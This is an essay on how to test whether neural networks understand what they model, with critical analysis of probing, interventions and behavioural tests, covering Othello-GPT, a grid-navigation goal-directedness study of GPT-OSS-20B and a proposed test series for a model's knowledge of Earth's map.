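A sceptic can object that being able to decode a state from a network doesn't show that the network understands it. A climate model has no variable for jet streams, but a classifier could find them in the simulated winds, and nobody would say that the climate model understands jet streams. For Othello-GPT, Beckmann and Queloz reply that the board is linearly decodable, that the directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, and that edits to the board change the moves. The second reply is the weakest, as they partly concede, because a fainter version of the same arrangement appears with random transformations of the moves, and nobody has shown that the network uses it. The edits are better evidence, but they don't fully answer the sceptic, because moving the simulated jet stream would presumably also change the simulated weather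 in predictable ways.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower standard for understanding, which doesn't require anything like a human mind. A system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable rules connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to derive the property. To check for memorising, a researcher changes details that shouldn't matter and sees whether the predictions stay the same. This tests behaviour, even though the definition requires an internal model.

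Freeborn also argues that a probe fitted afterwards is evidence that the network carries some information, but that a derivation counts as the system's own only if the system runs it in normal use. It can be hard to say where the system ends, even in Freeborn's simplest example. A network learns a formula for a doughnut-shaped surface from individual points, and a separate program traces the surface and counts its holes. The main text treats this program as part of the system, but a footnote calls the surface-tracing step the investigator's tool. If the footnote is right, the network carries the information that there is one hole but hasn't derived it.

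Freeborn concludes that deep learning systems often have real but fractured understanding, meaning that they combine many locally reliable fragments instead of a few general principles. That would explain why the same system can handle difficult cases and fail at easy ones. If competence does come in fragments, success on one set of questions is weak evidence of success on the next, so researchers need either very broad behavioural tests or some knowledge of the fragments.

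### A study that used both

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* to ask whether a model pursues a goal. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because an agent that walks away from a goal might not be trying to reach it, or might be wrong about where the goal is. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that such differences between an agent's internal model and its environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals.

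The researchers gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B a grid written in text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the model's position. The model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, and from open space to mazes. The researchers used a standard path-finding program to work out which moves lay on a shortest path. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves did, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grids made no significant difference, which is the kind of stability Freeborn asks for.

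The researchers then decoded a map from the residual stream at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe received an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% at best, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe usually placed the goal within two cells of its true position, but it was poor at finding walls.

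These accuracies need a baseline, because the outer wall makes up 40 of the 121 cells in an 11 × 11 grid and a probe could learn to recognise those from their coordinates. The linear probe's low score is also weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the model stores the map non-linearly. A linear probe can only add the contributions of the activation and the coordinates, but the contents of a cell depend on the two in combination. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Othello experiments, would be a fairer test.

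#### Wrong on the grid, right on the map

Suppose the goal is five cells directly above the model, with no walls nearby, so the only correct move is up. If the decoded map puts the goal one column too far to the right, a shortest path on that map can start with a move up or right. Moving right would be a mistake on the true grid but sensible on the decoded map.

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers take this as evidence that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal.

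Probe error could produce the same effect. Imagine that the model knows exactly where the goal is and moves right by accident. If the probe misplaces the goal by one column, and is equally likely to err in either direction, it will excuse half of all such accidents. The published percentages also make it possible to estimate how often each map was the only one that fitted a move:

| Grid | Right on true grid | Right on decoded map | Right only on decoded map | Right only on true grid |
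| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 12.8% | 13.1% |

If the probe read the model's beliefs accurately and the model acted on them, the decoded map should explain more of the model's moves than the true grid does. It explains fewer on small grids and about the same number on large ones. On small grids, most of the disagreement between the decoded map and the true grid must be probe error, since the model's moves were almost perfect. On large grids, the tie could come from probe error alone or from a noisy reading of beliefs that were wrong.

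The researchers suggest that picking a single position for the goal hides the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true grid did. But part of that improvement is automatic, because moves to the left and right both count as correct when possible goals lie on both sides of the model. A better control would be to displace the true positions by the probe's typical error in random directions. If those maps also accounted for about 58% of the wrong moves, the decoded maps would explain those moves no better than random errors do.

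Some wrong moves also have other causes. In grids that contained a useless key, 75% of the wrong moves went towards it.

The interventions don't settle the question either. The researchers copied activations from a run in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Copying them at a single layer changed none of 456 moves, while copying them at every layer always worked. But replacing every layer at the token just before the answer copies in the other run's answer, so that result isn't evidence of a map. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link. Their study gives good evidence that rough positions can be decoded, but not that the model acts on the decoded map.

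### What access, labels and cost allow

Outside researchers can't record the activations of most leading commercial models, so they can test only claims about answers and coherence. Decoding a similar open model doesn't show what a commercial model's hidden states contain, because networks with the same outputs can work differently inside.

Some researchers look for indirect signs of knowledge in a closed model's outputs, but these are easy to overinterpret. In *Edit Spillover as a Probe*, Li and Chu (2026) studied image editors that make unrequested changes. When told to rename a noodle shop on its sign, one editor also changed the name on a distant menu. That example is striking, but their main statistic is weaker evidence. They report that, at every distance from the edit, 40–58% of unrequested changes had a related meaning, and treat this as direct evidence of world understanding. But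 they set the threshold for "related" near the median similarity, so about half of the changes would have passed whatever the editor understood.

Even when a company reveals a reasoning model's output probabilities, they may not show how uncertain the model was. Once GPT-OSS-20B had finished reasoning, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, even when the choice had been doubtful. Arghal and colleagues therefore ran the model ten times on each grid and counted how often it chose each move.

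Probes need labels, and the choice of labels affects what a probe learns. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, a probe meant to detect politicians may learn to detect people if all the negative examples are about objects, or politics in general if they are about non-political people. A test of whether a model's answers agree with one another may not need any labels.

Fitting a linear probe takes little work once the activations are saved. Interventions take more, as Joshi and colleagues note, because researchers have to run many edits and often need people to judge the results. It therefore makes sense to use probes to decide which edits to try.

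Researchers also have to choose which activations to decode and when. In a transformer, the activation at one token is only part of what the later layers can use, so Li and colleagues suggest treating the activations of all the input tokens at a layer as the network's internal state. In the grid study, the probe's accuracy on the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while another decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Plans of five or more moves, however, were easier to decode before the reasoning. A researcher who decoded the activations at only one of these times would therefore underestimate what they contain about either the next move or the map and longer plans.

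### Testing the claim "this model knows the map of the Earth"

This claim could mean anything from naming the right continent to calculating distances on a globe. The following tests start with the cheapest and should all use the same model:

1. Ask whether each point on a grid is land or water, in several wordings, and record the margins. A high AUC against the real coastlines shows that the model can distinguish land from water, even if it answers "Land" everywhere. A low AUC in every wording means only that this question doesn't bring out the knowledge.
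2. Ask for the same geography in other ways, such as the coordinates of towns or which of two towns is further north, and let the model reason. If it succeeds here after failing the first test, the question was the problem. If it fails at everything, it can't answer questions about where places are, and for most users that settles the matter.
3. Check whether the answers agree. Ask for the distances between 40 towns, which makes 780 pairs, and find the positions on a globe that fit them best. A close fit means that the answers behave as if they came from a single map. A poor fit suggests a collection of separate facts, however good the picture from the first test looked. Then describe long journeys with unexpected turns and ask where they end. A model that gets the distances right and the journeys wrong may have a good map but lose its place on it.
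4. Decode each town's position on a globe and compare the probe with static embeddings and with a predictor that knows only the country. If the probe also puts towns in the right order within countries, then more than the country is decodable. If it doesn't, the earlier results still stand, because a linear probe can miss information that the model uses.
5. Edit the decoded position. Move Lille to Marseille in the activations, then ask for its latitude, the nearest sea and the distance to Barcelona. Both cities are in France, so changing a label for the country can't produce the right answers. If all three answers change correctly, and random edits of the same size don't have this effect, the model uses the position. If nothing changes, the researcher should try other layers and tokens before concluding that it doesn't.
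6. Test the method only if the claim mentions one. To find out whether the model calculates distances on a globe or on a flat chart, move decoded positions 10° to the east. On a globe this is about 1,110 km at the equator but only 560 km at 60° north. If the model's distances change by half as much in the north, it is treating the Earth as round. If they change by the same amount, it is using something more like a flat chart, even if its answers near the equator are correct.
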